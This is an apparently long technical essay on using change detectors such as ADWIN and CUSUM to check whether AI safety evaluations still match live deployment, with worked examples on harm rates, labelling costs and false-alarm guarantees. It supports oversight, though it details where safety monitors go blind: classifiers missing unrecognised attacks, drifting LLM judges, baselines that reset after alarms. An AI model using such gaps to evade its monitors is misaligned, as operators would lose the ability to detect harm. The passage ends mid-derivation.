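# Change-Detection Tests as a Check on Whether AI Safety Evaluations Still Describe Live Use

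## What the monitor is supposed to tell an operator

Before releasing an AI model, its developer runs safety evaluations, which measure how often the model misbehaves on a chosen set of prompts. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish the results as evidence that a model is safe enough for public use. After release, the model receives live traffic, the conversations and tasks that people bring to it. Both the traffic and the system change from month to month, so a misbehavior rate measured in March may be a poor estimate of the rate in September.

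Statisticians have long had change detectors, rules that read a stream of numbers one value at a time and raise an alarm when the distribution behind them seems to have changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys uses from industrial quality control to power networks and epidemics. Two detectors common in machine learning are ADWIN, which compares older and newer stretches of a stream, and the Page-Hinkley test, which accumulates departures from an average. An operator, the company or agency that runs a model, could apply one of them to live traffic and take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the safety evaluation still holds. Whether that inference is sound depends on which numbers go into the stream and on the reference, the data or number the detector compares them with.

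There is demand for a signal of this kind. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, reports that practitioners asked how to set performance baselines and wanted thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world. In Europe, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models commit to monitoring after release. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they may define by time, by who has access or by what the model can do. A detector's alarm would be a natural trigger point if it carried the right information.

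### One harm function, two averages

A model answers a single prompt, x, many times, and a fixed grading rule marks each answer as harmful or not. The share of answers marked harmful is h(x). For most prompts in ordinary use, h(x) is zero or very close to it, but it may be large for a few.

The evaluation draws its prompts from some distribution Q, which the developer chose. Live prompts come from another distribution, P. Each gives its own average of h:

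evaluated rate = Σ Q(x) h(x)

live harm rate = Σ P(x) h(x)

The sums run over all possible prompts. For simplicity, each conversation counts as one prompt, x, which includes everything before the response. The harm rate is then the share of conversations in which the response counts as misbehaviour.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model's measured harm rate also depends on how the evaluators elicit, score and sample its answers, and on whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response is the one that bears on live use, since users receive responses,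 and readers cannot calculate it from the published figures.

An evaluation also only estimates the model's average harm rate on the kind of prompts it uses. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench suite. At 2 in 1,000, the same formula gives 35%. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts therefore does little to distinguish the two rates. Kaur finds that it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harmful answers at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 below 5%. An operator who wants to know whether live use still matches the evaluation may be comparing it with an imprecise estimate.

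### Four ways an evaluation stops describing use

The incoming prompts may change because a school term begins, a competitor shuts down, or a recipe for tricking the model spreads on a forum. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add new tools and world events to these causes. If P changes but h does not, so that the model's answer to any given prompt stays the same, the change is called input shift, or covariate shift.

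The system's responses may change even when users' behavior does not, for example because the developer releases a new model version, rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or connects a new tool. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the retrieval system, the feedback loop with users and the refusal policy among the possible sources of change. The same question then gets a different answer, and h changes.

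The standard of harm may change too. A regulator might widen the definition of dangerous medical advice, or a company might decide that agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if the help never comes. The old evaluation is then based on an outdated standard, even though the model and its users haven't changed. The stream stays flat if the operator keeps grading by the old rule, but switching to the new rule makes it jump that day and sets off an alarm caused by the change in grading.

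Finally, the evaluation prompts may never have resembled real use. Developers often pick prompts that are likely to cause failures, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the results a poor estimate of how often failures occur in real use. Kaur compared two public suites of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because those queries represent ordinary use, the comparison does not measure how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

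A little bookkeeping shows what a detector can make of all this. Let P₀ and h₀ stand for live prompts and harm on the day of release, and Pₜ and hₜ for the same things t days later. The gap between today's live rate and the evaluated rate splits into three parts:

Σ Pₜ(x) hₜ(x) − Σ Pₜ(x) h₀(x), the effect of changed responses or a changed standard

Σ Pₜ(x) h₀(x) − Σ P₀(x) h₀(x), the effect of changed prompts

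Σ P₀(x) h₀(x) − Σ Q(x) h₀(x), the mismatch on the day of release

The mismatch does not depend on t, so it is the same on every day from the first. A detector that compares live traffic with earlier live traffic measures only the sum of the other two parts, which does not involve Q. It can at best detect new prompts and new responses, and it would run for years without flagging an evaluation that had been wrong from the start.

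In Kaur's extreme case, all the harm comes from prompts that the evaluation almost never samples but that live users send almost all the time. The evaluation comes back clean even though the live harm rate is close to one, and further draws from Q might not reveal the harm, however many are made. Kaur concludes that a clean result puts no upper limit on live harm unless some further assumption links the two distributions, and a change detector does not supply that assumption.

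One could instead use the evaluated rate as the reference and test graded live conversations against it. An alarm in the first week would then point to a mismatch between the evaluation and live use. This works only if the evaluation was meant to reproduce live frequencies. A suite of hostile prompts may yield a harm rate of 5% for a model that causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations, and the developer would learn nothing new from an alarm over that difference.

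The term "concept drift" has a strict and a loose definition, so it may not tell an operator which change a detector tests for. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for drift detection, uses "concept drift" only for a change in the probability of a label given the input, and calls a change in the inputs "data drift". *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the labels for given inputs the same. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If prompts are the inputs and verdicts of harm are the labels, a new model version that answers old questions more dangerously is concept drift under either definition, while a new group of users is concept drift only under the loose one. An operator who buys a "concept drift detector" should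 ask which definition it uses.

### What can go into the stream

An operator can't stream h(x) directly, so they have to choose something that each conversation yields. Only some of the options require labels, which are trusted judgments of whether a given response was harmful or wrong.

| Stream | Does it need labels? | What can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt features, such as topic, language or length | No | New prompts |
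| Refusals | No, though some rule must recognise a refusal | New prompts, or a model that refuses more or less readily |
| Safety-classifier scores | Not in live use; building the classifier took labels | New prompts, new responses, or a new classifier |
| Graded harms | Yes | New prompts or responses that alter the harm rate, or a new grading rule |
| User ratings | No; users volunteer verdicts of their own | New responses, new tastes, or a change in who bothers to rate |

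Prompt features are the easiest signals to collect but the least directly related to harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for moderating toxic text, includes a monitor for broad shifts in language, which cannot determine whether a shift matters for safety. The framework therefore adds four narrower monitors, including one for attacks on people's identity and one for the risk of missing toxic content. Refusals reflect the model's behaviour more directly but are hard to interpret. A rise in refusals could mean that more people are asking for dangerous things, or that an update has made the model refuse more harmless requests.

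A safety classifier is a second model that reads a prompt and its response and marks the pair as safe or unsafe. It already scores every conversation, so its scores are the obvious thing to watch. But as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) explain in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the classifier passes harmful conversations that it fails to recognise, so the count of blocked conversations does not change. An operator watching that count could therefore miss a successful attack.

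Graded harms are the only stream in the table that measures the harm rate, and they are expensive because they need labels. Rao and colleagues report the complaint that true labels in live use are often late, costly or missing. Many operators would use a language model as the judge. Sandoval and Topcu had a small OpenAI model apply a written policy to two data sets that human annotators had already labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the annotators was 0.84 on one set and 0.77 on the other.

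That is respectable agreement, but even a small error rate matters when harm is rare. If the true harm rate were 1 per 1,000, a judge that caught every harmful response and wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would report about 6 per 1,000, and five of those six would be mistakes. If the true rate doubled, the judge would report about 7, so the operator would see the doubling as a rise of one sixth.

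User ratings avoid the cost of grading responses, but they come only from users who choose to give them. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A high rating also doesn't show that a response was safe, because someone who asked for help with a fraud may rate the help very highly.

### How far a change in prompts can move the harm rate

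Suppose that the system and the grading rule stay fixed and only the prompts change. There is then a limit on how far the harm rate can move. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no prompt in common. It equals the smallest share of traffic that one would have to replace to turn one mix of prompts into the other. For any harm function with values between 0 and 1,

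|Σ P(x) h(x) − Σ Q(x) h(x)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof starts by subtracting ½ from h, which leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged because P and Q each sum to 1. Since h(x) − ½ is at most ½ in absolute value, the difference cannot exceed ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is the distance. Theorem 1 of *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a more general version for any loss with known bounds. Machine-learning researchers know the inequality from work on applying a classifier to new data. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits that form to Ben-David and colleagues, and adds that under covariate shift it can be calculated from the input distributions alone.

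The monitor is supposed to measure how much the prompts have changed, without using labels, and give an operator an upper limit on how much the harm rate has changed. If 2% of traffic were different, for example, the harm rate would have moved by at most two percentage points.

An increase of two percentage points is severe for a rare harm. Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and 0.1% of traffic moves from prompts that never cause harm to prompts that always do. The distance between the old and new mixes is only 0.001, but the harm rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. If 2% of traffic moves, the bound allows a rate of up to 21 in 1,000. To guarantee that a rate of 1 in 1,000 changes by no more than a tenth, an operator would have to show that no more than one conversation in 10,000 had changed.

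Assuming that the new prompts always cause harm is extreme. If they cause harm one time in ten, they must make up 1% of traffic to double the rate of harm, which is still a small change to detect among differences in topic and sentence length. An operator also cannot measure the distance directly, because two samples of free text seldom contain the same conversation, so a direct count puts the distance near 1 even when nothing has changed. In practice, operators measure the distance between summaries of the prompts, such as their topics, but a summary can stay the same while the dangerous details within a topic change.

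The bound is loose in the other direction as well. If a fifth of all traffic moves from recipes to homework, the distance is about 0.2, but the harm rate may not change. The bound gives the worst case over every possible harm function, and the change under the real one is usually smaller. So a detector on prompt features can miss a small change that is dangerous, and it can also raise an alarm over a large, harmless one.

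### False alarms, delay and what the guarantees assume

The homework case also shows that "false alarm" has two meanings. The alarm is statistically correct because the distribution of prompts did change, but an operator who wants to know about harm would call it false because nothing relevant has changed. The published guarantees cover false alarms in the statistical sense.

Every detector has a threshold for how much evidence triggers an alarm. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm, but it also causes more false alarms from chance fluctuations. Xie and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a simulated stream whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The random variation is ten times as large as the rise, so the change is not visible in a plot. With a threshold of 2, a standard detector raises its alarm 60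 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. An operator needs this figure converted into days. For a service that handles a million conversations a day, an average run length of one million observations means roughly one false alarm a day. Because the figure is an average, a detector that runs for long enough can be expected to raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test provides a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the stream, however often someone checks it.

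Such guarantees rest on assumptions about the data. Stationarity means that the distribution stays the same until the change the detector is looking for. Live traffic violates this assumption because it varies with the time of day, the day of the week and holidays, so a detector that is working correctly may flag an ordinary Monday morning as a change. Independence means that one observation carries no information about the next. Xie doubts that conversations with language models meet this assumption, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their results back into later prompts.

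Kaur's correction for clustered test prompts shows how much dependence can increase variance. If observations come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance of the total is 3.4 times what it would be if the observations were independent. One person running a script can create such a group in a minute. A detector tuned for independent data would flag ordinary clustering as change and raise more false alarms than its stated limit allows.

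### A million conversations a day

To compare detectors, suppose a service handles a million conversations a day. Its harm rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 and stays there, so the daily number of harmful responses rises from about 1,000 to about 2,000. This change is easier to detect than many would be in practice, since harm can be much rarer. Williams and colleagues, for example, report misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations.

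Suppose first that every conversation immediately gets a trusted label. The daily count then varies by chance by about 32 either way if conversations are independent, and by about 58 with the clustering just described. An extra thousand would stand out clearly in both cases.

The average delay also has a theoretical lower limit. For independent data and rare false alarms, Xie and colleagues give it as approximately the natural logarithm of the average run length, divided by the information each observation carries about the change. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000, that information (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is only about 0.0004 per conversation, because nearly every conversation is harmless both before and after the rise. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, the limit is about 51,000 conversations, which the service handles in about 75 minutes.

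Now suppose the operator can label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day. The change raises the expected number of harmful responses among them from one to two a day, but even before the change, more than a quarter of days would have two or more. With the same tolerance of one false alarm a year, even an ideal detector given both rates in advance needs at least about 33,000 labels, or 33 days, to detect the change. By then the service has produced about 33,000 more harmful responses than it would have at the old rate.

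## ADWIN tested on simulated coin flips

The ideal detector in the last example was given both harm rates in advance. A real operator has only an estimate of the old rate and does not know the new one. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", a detector that needs neither rate. It takes a sequence of values between 0 and 1 and looks for a past point where their average changed. Its main setting, delta (δ), is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how easily it raises an alarm.

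A stream of harm labels, 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, has the same form as a series of biased coin flips. *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams* (Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh, 2014) tested ADWIN on simulated flips of this kind. Its results therefore describe the best case for a safety monitor, in which every conversation gets a trusted label and conversations are independent of one another.

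### How the window grows and shrinks

ADWIN keeps a window of past values and adds each new value at the recent end. For every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, it compares the difference between the two parts' averages with a threshold. If no difference exceeds the threshold, ADWIN keeps all the values. If any difference does, it raises an alarm, discards old data, and repeats the test on the remaining values until no difference exceeds the threshold.

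Because ADWIN tries every split, the operator doesn't have to guess how fast the stream will change. ADWIN can detect a large jump from a split with only a few new values, and a small jump once many new values have accumulated. A detector with a fixed-length window handles only one of these cases well.

A window of a million values has 999,999 possible splits, which is too many to test repeatedly, so ADWIN groups the values into buckets and stores a summary of each. In Menelaus, a Python library of change detectors, each new value starts in its own bucket. When a sixth bucket of the same size appears, the program merges the two oldest into one of twice the size, and it applies the same rule to the larger buckets. A million values then fit into fewer than 90 buckets, and ADWIN tests only the splits between buckets. This takes little computation, but the splits it can test are far apart in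 the oldest part of the window, where each bucket covers 131,072 values.

### A rigorous threshold and a practical one

Suppose the older part of the window has n₀ values and the newer part n₁, with n values in all. The threshold depends on an effective sample size:

m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

This number is always smaller than the smaller of the two parts. With a million old values and 1,000 new ones, m is 999, so a long history cannot make up for a shortage of new data. A large amount of new data also cannot make up for a small reference.

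Bifet and Gavaldà give two versions of the threshold. The rigorous one is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded values can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution. The inequality has to cover the worst case, and for values between 0 and 1 the worst case is a fair coin, with a variance of 1/4. The version for practical use takes account of σ², the variance of the values in the window:

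ε = √( 2σ² ln(2/δ′) / m ) + 2 ln(2/δ′) / 3m

Here δ′ is delta corrected for the number of splits. The strict correction divides delta by n. Menelaus divides it by the natural logarithm of n, which Bifet and Gavaldà considered sufficient in practice, according to a comment in the code.

ADWIN's practical and rigorous thresholds give similar results for a fair coin. Suppose ADWIN has seen 1,000 fair flips when someone swaps in a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. At a delta of 0.002, the practical threshold, with the correction that Menelaus uses, falls to 0.2, the size of the change, after about 200 flips of the new coin. The rigorous threshold takes about 225. But harm labels with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 have a variance of about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller than a fair coin's, and only the practical threshold is lower when the variance is lower.

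Small differences between versions of these formulas can invalidate the guarantee. Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* restates the rigorous threshold with an m twice as large, which lowers the threshold by a factor of about 1.4, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer supports the limit on false alarms. Menelaus has an option that a code comment describes as being for "totally rigorous performance guarantees", but it replaces n in the formula with the logarithm of n. For a window of a million values, this makes the threshold about 30% lower than the proof requires.

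### A limit on each check

Theorem 3.1 of the 2007 paper has two parts, and both apply "at every time step":

- If the true average has stayed constant within the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
- If the window splits into an older and a newer part whose true averages differ by more than 2ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

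The first part follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a difference of ε or more at a single split to 2 exp(−2mε²). With the rigorous threshold as ε, this bound equals δ/(2n). A window of n values has n − 1 splits, so the chances add up to less than δ. The second part follows similarly, because a true gap of more than 2ε can produce an observed gap below ε only if chance accounts for a difference of more than ε.

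The values must lie within known bounds and be independent of one another. Harm labels have known bounds, but live conversations may well not be independent.

The Menelaus documentation for delta omits the words "at this step". It states that "ADWIN will incorrectly detect drift with at most probability delta", which programmers could reasonably read as a limit on false alarms over the monitor's whole life. The same sentence also states that ADWIN will correctly detect drift with probability 1 − delta, but omits the condition that the change must exceed twice the threshold.

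The missing words make a large difference at the library's default settings, where delta is 0.002 and the program runs its test once every 32 values. A service with a million labelled conversations a day would run 31,250 tests a day, and a limit of 0.002 on each test would allow about 62 false alarms a day.

*When to Retrain* (2026), a study of when to update models on changing data, treats delta as the number of false alarms an operator will tolerate rather than a threshold tuned by experiment. However, the study chose its own value, 0.002, by experiment. That value produced no false alarms during calibration, while 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt change.

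In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored a language model that judges another model's answers. Li describes a common industry practice of testing the gap between the judge's scores and human labels at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives. On simulated streams in which nothing changed, this procedure raised a false alarm 75% of the time. The test was not ADWIN and used a much looser setting, but both limit the chance of a false alarm on each test rather than over the whole stream.

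The original proof also has a gap because it treats the length of ADWIN's window as fixed. The length depends on the data, since earlier tests determine which values remain in the window. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) point this out in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* and call the original analysis incomplete. Their proof covers every window that could arise in a run of T values. It uses a slightly different threshold with delta set to 1/T³, and it limits the chance of any false alarm during the run to 2/T. For a window of a million values, I calculate that their threshold is between 1.4 and 2 times as high as the 2007 threshold with a delta of 0.002.

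A limit of that kind covers a whole run, but the operator has to fix the length of the run in advance.

### What the simulated coins showed

ADWIN raised far fewer false alarms on simulated coin flips than its guarantee allows. Pears and colleagues ran it on 200,000 bits whose average never changed, with 100 trials at each setting. They set delta to 0.1 and tested every 32 bits, so the guarantee allowed 625 false alarms per run. ADWIN averaged 6.29 with a fair coin and 0.64 with a coin that averaged 0.05, the closest of their coins to a harm rate.

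If the service above also had a hundredth of the false alarms its setting permits, it would have about one every two days instead of 62 a day. The theorem does not guarantee this lower rate, which depends on the labels behaving like independent coin flips.

Bifet and Gavaldà compared ADWIN with an earlier method by João Gama and colleagues on streams whose average rises slowly. Gama's method tracks a model's overall error rate, issues a warning when the rate crosses one threshold and declares a change when it crosses a higher one. After a long stable period, a slow rise barely changes the overall rate, but ADWIN can compare recent values with older ones. Pears and colleagues report that ADWIN did better on almost every measure, including sensitivity to slow changes.

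ADWIN can raise several alarms for a single change, so an operator can't infer the number of changes from the number of alarms. Pears and colleagues doubled the average of a simulated stream from 0.01 to 0.02 after 100,000 bits. ADWIN raised its first alarm 2,911 bits later and four more within the next 700 bits, although nothing else had changed. When the average rose to 0.04, it raised seven alarms. Pears and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to ADWIN's bucket compression. Another possible cause is old data, since Komiyama and colleagues note that the part of the data ADWIN keeps after a cut can still include values from before the change.

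ADWIN's results are more mixed when the stream consists of a model's errors. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran it at default settings on streams of 20,000 values with a change halfway through. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one family of streams, and its overall false-alarm figure was 0.18. The model kept learning as the data came in, so its error rate could move without any change in the data, which may explain some of the false alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) ranks ADWIN first among detectors at finding true changes across many data sets, but reports that it is more prone to false alarms than the Page-Hinkley test.

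ADWIN also has trouble detecting changes in short streams. At a delta of 0.002, a window of 100 values split in half has a rigorous threshold of 0.49, so the average would have to move by about half the scale. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran ADWIN and four other detectors on conversations of 100 turns and found that a single conversation could reveal only very large drops in quality.

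### Doubling a harm rate of 1 in 1,000

In the earlier example, the service's harm rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a difference of 0.001. The table shows how many new labelled conversations ADWIN needs before its threshold is low enough to detect that difference, assuming a delta of 0.002 and a window that already contains a million labelled conversations at the old rate.

| Threshold | New labelled conversations |
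|---|---|
| Practical, with delta divided by ln n | About 32,000 |
| Practical, with delta divided by n | About 74,000 |
| Practical, with delta divided by ln n, at half the size of the change | About 122,000 |
| Rigorous | Never low enough |

The first row is the setting in Menelaus. After about 32,000 new conversations, the threshold equals the change, and an alarm is about as likely as not. This fits the coin experiment, where a doubling from 1 in 100 took 2,911 bits to detect, because harm that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to detect. The 32,000 figure is lower than the approximate limit of 51,000 conversations given earlier for an ideal detector, but that detector was allowed only one false alarm a year.

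The third row is based on the second part of the theorem, which guarantees detection only when the change is more than twice the threshold. The theorem covers only the rigorous threshold, so there is no proven guarantee of detection even with 122,000 conversations.

The rigorous threshold falls to 0.001 only if the effective sample size, m, exceeds 12 million, which would take about 25 million labelled conversations on each side of the change. With a reference of one million conversations, m can never exceed one million, so the threshold stays above 0.0035 however long the operator waits.

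If every conversation gets a label, the service collects 32,000 labels in about 46 minutes. At 1,000 labels a day, it takes 32 days, and collecting the reference of one million would have taken almost three years. If an operator starts with only a month of labels at that rate, or 30,000 conversations, the practical threshold never falls below about 0.0013, so ADWIN is likely to miss the doubling no matter how much new data arrives.

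### What happens to the reference after an alarm

Suppose ADWIN does detect the doubling. It discards old conversations until its window consists mostly of conversations at the new rate, and the remaining old ones soon follow. Its baseline is then 2 harmful responses per 1,000. If the rate stays there, ADWIN should not raise another alarm. If the rate doubles again, ADWIN raises an alarm and its baseline becomes 4 per 1,000. An operator who checks the monitor a month later sees no recent alarms, even though the harm rate is four times what it was at release.

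This behaviour suits ADWIN's original purpose. Bifet and Gavaldà built it to help programs that learn from a stream discard outdated examples, and for such programs the latest stable period is the right reference. A safety evaluation, however, is a claim about one particular rate, which remains the reference even after live traffic has moved away from it. When ADWIN raises no alarm, this means only that it has detected no change within its current window.

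If ADWIN starts on the day of release, its window never includes the evaluation results, and its first reference is live traffic from that day. An operator could load the graded evaluation results first, but ADWIN would discard them after the first large change, when the comparison matters most.

ADWIN's window also provides an estimate of the current average. As part of the remedy, an operator can, with almost no extra work, compare that estimate with the evaluated rate after every alarm or every week. The comparison needs its own margin of error, and the evaluated rate can't come from a suite of hostile prompts.

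A more thorough remedy is a frozen reference, which the operator sets once and no alarm can replace. Li's monitor tests whether the average quality score has fallen more than 0.05 below a reference value that Li calculated from earlier data. That value stays fixed while the monitor runs, so a gradual decline in quality can't lower it.

The margin of 0.05 allows for error in the bar itself. The main drawback of freezing is that the reference keeps whatever error it started with, whereas a growing window gradually averages that error out. The margin is modest on a quality score between 0 and 1, but it would let a harm rate of 1 per 1,000 rise to 51 per 1,000. If the older part of the window held the results of a 3,000-prompt evaluation, the size that Kaur's calculation called for, ADWIN with its practical threshold would detect only a rise of about 11 per 1,000 or more, even after a million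 live conversations.

The grading also has to stay fixed. If the judge is a language model and its provider updates it, the live rate may move away from the frozen one even though the service behaves as before. To detect this, Li keeps a set of human-labeled answers and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The check detected a new version of the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the check found the right cause in 110 of 120 runs. The human labels and repeated scoring cost money, and the check covers only the judge, so the operator still needs a second test for the service.

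A frozen reference can also become outdated. Xie cites work on groups of AI agents in which fixed baselines may be inadequate because the agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. If the test monitors prompt features, almost any service's traffic will eventually differ from its launch-day traffic, and the alarm will then stay on. If the test monitors graded harms, a lasting alarm is more useful because it means that the evaluated rate no longer applies, but it can't reveal a second change after the first.

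At that point the operator has to run a new safety evaluation and keep its result fixed as the next reference. Oda notes that a limit on false alarms applies separately to each reference, so a limit for the life of the service has to be divided among them. One way is to make the share for the r-th reference proportional to 1/r². With a total limit of 5%, the first reference would get about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%, so each new monitor would need somewhat stronger evidence than the last to raise an alarm.

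## The Page-Hinkley test, from factory inspection to harm rates

Factory inspectors used frozen references long before ADWIN. A specification sets the acceptable share of defective items, and the inspector needs to know when a machine starts to exceed it. Walter Shewhart's control charts, developed in the 1920s and 1930s, compare each new measurement with a fixed limit and ignore earlier ones. Xie and colleagues explain that this wastes information, especially when the change is small. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from one item to the next. His rule is called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", and the Page-Hinkley test in software libraries is a variant of it.

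The rule applies directly to AI safety if we treat a harmful response as a defective item and the evaluated harm rate as the specification.

### Adding up the evidence

CUSUM needs two rates: the old harm rate, p₀, and a higher rate, p₁, that the operator wants to detect. Each labelled conversation is evidence for one or the other. The measure of that evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the label's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one:

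harmful response: ln(p₁ / p₀)

harmless response: ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

In the running example, where the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a harmful response adds 0.693 and a harmless one subtracts 0.0010. CUSUM keeps a total, W, that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + evidence from conversation t)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, h.

One harmful response lifts the total from 0 to 0.693, and about 692 harmless ones in a row bring it back to 0. At the old rate of about one harmful response per 1,000 conversations, the total keeps returning to 0. At the new rate of about one per 500, it climbs by an average of 0.00039 per conversation.

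Without the reset at zero, the rule would be almost useless for a service that had been running well. After a year at a million conversations a day, the total would be about −112,000, and at the doubled rate it would take another 290 days just to get back to zero. With the reset, the operator also doesn't have to guess when the change began. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) shows that W always equals the largest total that any possible starting point would give.

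### What the threshold guarantees

If conversations are independent and the old rate is p₀, a threshold of h gives an average run length of at least e^h conversations. In the proof, a separate test starts at every conversation and adds up evidence from there without resetting. When nothing has changed, each test has at most an e^(−h) chance of ever reaching h. CUSUM raises its alarm as soon as one of them reaches h. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that the average wait for that alarm is at least e^h.

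Lorden also asked how short the detection delay can be in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment after the least favourable data. His answer is the approximate minimum used earlier, ln γ / I, where γ is the average run length and I is the average evidence per conversation after the change, here 0.00039. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives while the total is at zero, because the total can't go any lower (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). The approximation improves as false alarms become rarer, and in that limit CUSUM achieves the minimum. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved without approximation that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all detectors with a given average run length, provided its threshold gives exactly that run length.

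This is a strong result, but it applies to one definition of delay and to known distributions before and after the change. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison of CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure that measured the average delay for changes at different times. CUSUM had the shorter delay when the change came early in the stream, but the longer one when it came late. A service that has run normally for months may be closer to the late case.

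### The cost of detecting a doubled harm rate

If the service labels all of its million daily conversations, one false alarm a year means an average run length of 365 million conversations and a threshold of ln(365,000,000), or about 19.7. Dividing that threshold by 0.00039 gives the delay of about 51,000 labelled conversations mentioned earlier. An operator who keeps the same threshold but labels only 1,000 conversations a day would wait about 51 days for the alarm.

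That threshold is much stricter than this operator needs, because the average run length is measured in labels, not days. At 1,000 labels a day, 365 million labels would take 1,000 years to collect. Allowing one false alarm a year, or one per 365,000 labels, lowers the threshold to 12.8 and the delay to the 33 days given earlier.

The operator can cut the delay below 33 days by updating the total once a day, using all 1,000 labels together. When the total is updated after every conversation, the e^h guarantee counts each one as a new chance for a false alarm, even though 999 in 1,000 are harmless and barely move the total. With daily updates, an average run length of 365 updates needs a threshold of only ln 365, or 5.9. Each update carries 1,000 times as much evidence as a single label, so the delay falls to about 15 days. Lorden's formula gave a higher figure for single labels because it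 is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and one a year is too frequent when each label carries so little evidence.

The daily version is simple enough for a spreadsheet. The operator counts the day's harmful responses, subtracts 1.44, adds the result to the running total and replaces any negative total with zero. A total of 8.5 raises the alarm.

Rarer harms cost proportionally more. With the threshold of 19.7, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes about 510,000 labels.

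Labeling errors also increase the number of labels needed. The language-model judge described earlier wrongly flags one harmless response in 200, so a rise in the harm rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 appears as a rise in flags from about 6 to 7 per 1,000. Detecting that takes about 250,000 labels, five times as many as with perfect grading. A judge cheap enough to grade all million daily conversations would produce that many labels in six hours, while 1,000 trusted labels a day would take about two weeks to reveal the doubling. But if the judge began to flag 6 harmless responses in 1,000 instead of 5, the results would look almost the same as if the harm rate had doubled.

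### An average wait and a limit on each check

ADWIN's theorem limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, whereas an average run length is the mean wait for one. We can infer little from that mean about how soon a false alarm might come. A detector that raised a false alarm immediately half the time and after two years the other half would have an average run length of one year. CUSUM's waiting times are instead roughly memoryless, so with an average run length of one year, the chance of a false alarm is about 8% in the first month and 63% in the first year.

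The average run length is easier to use for planning because it converts directly into a number of needless investigations a year. It is less useful to an operator who must promise a regulator that a particular alarm is unlikely to be false. That operator needs an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### The version in software libraries

The usual software version does not ask for p₀ or p₁. It compares each value, xₜ, with the running mean of the stream so far, m̄ₜ, and subtracts a small allowance called the slack:

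Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m̄ₜ − slack)

An alarm follows when S exceeds a threshold.

For harm labels, this would be CUSUM in different units if the running mean were replaced by a fixed p₀. The slack and the threshold then follow from the change that the operator wants to detect:

L = ln(p₁ / p₀) + ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

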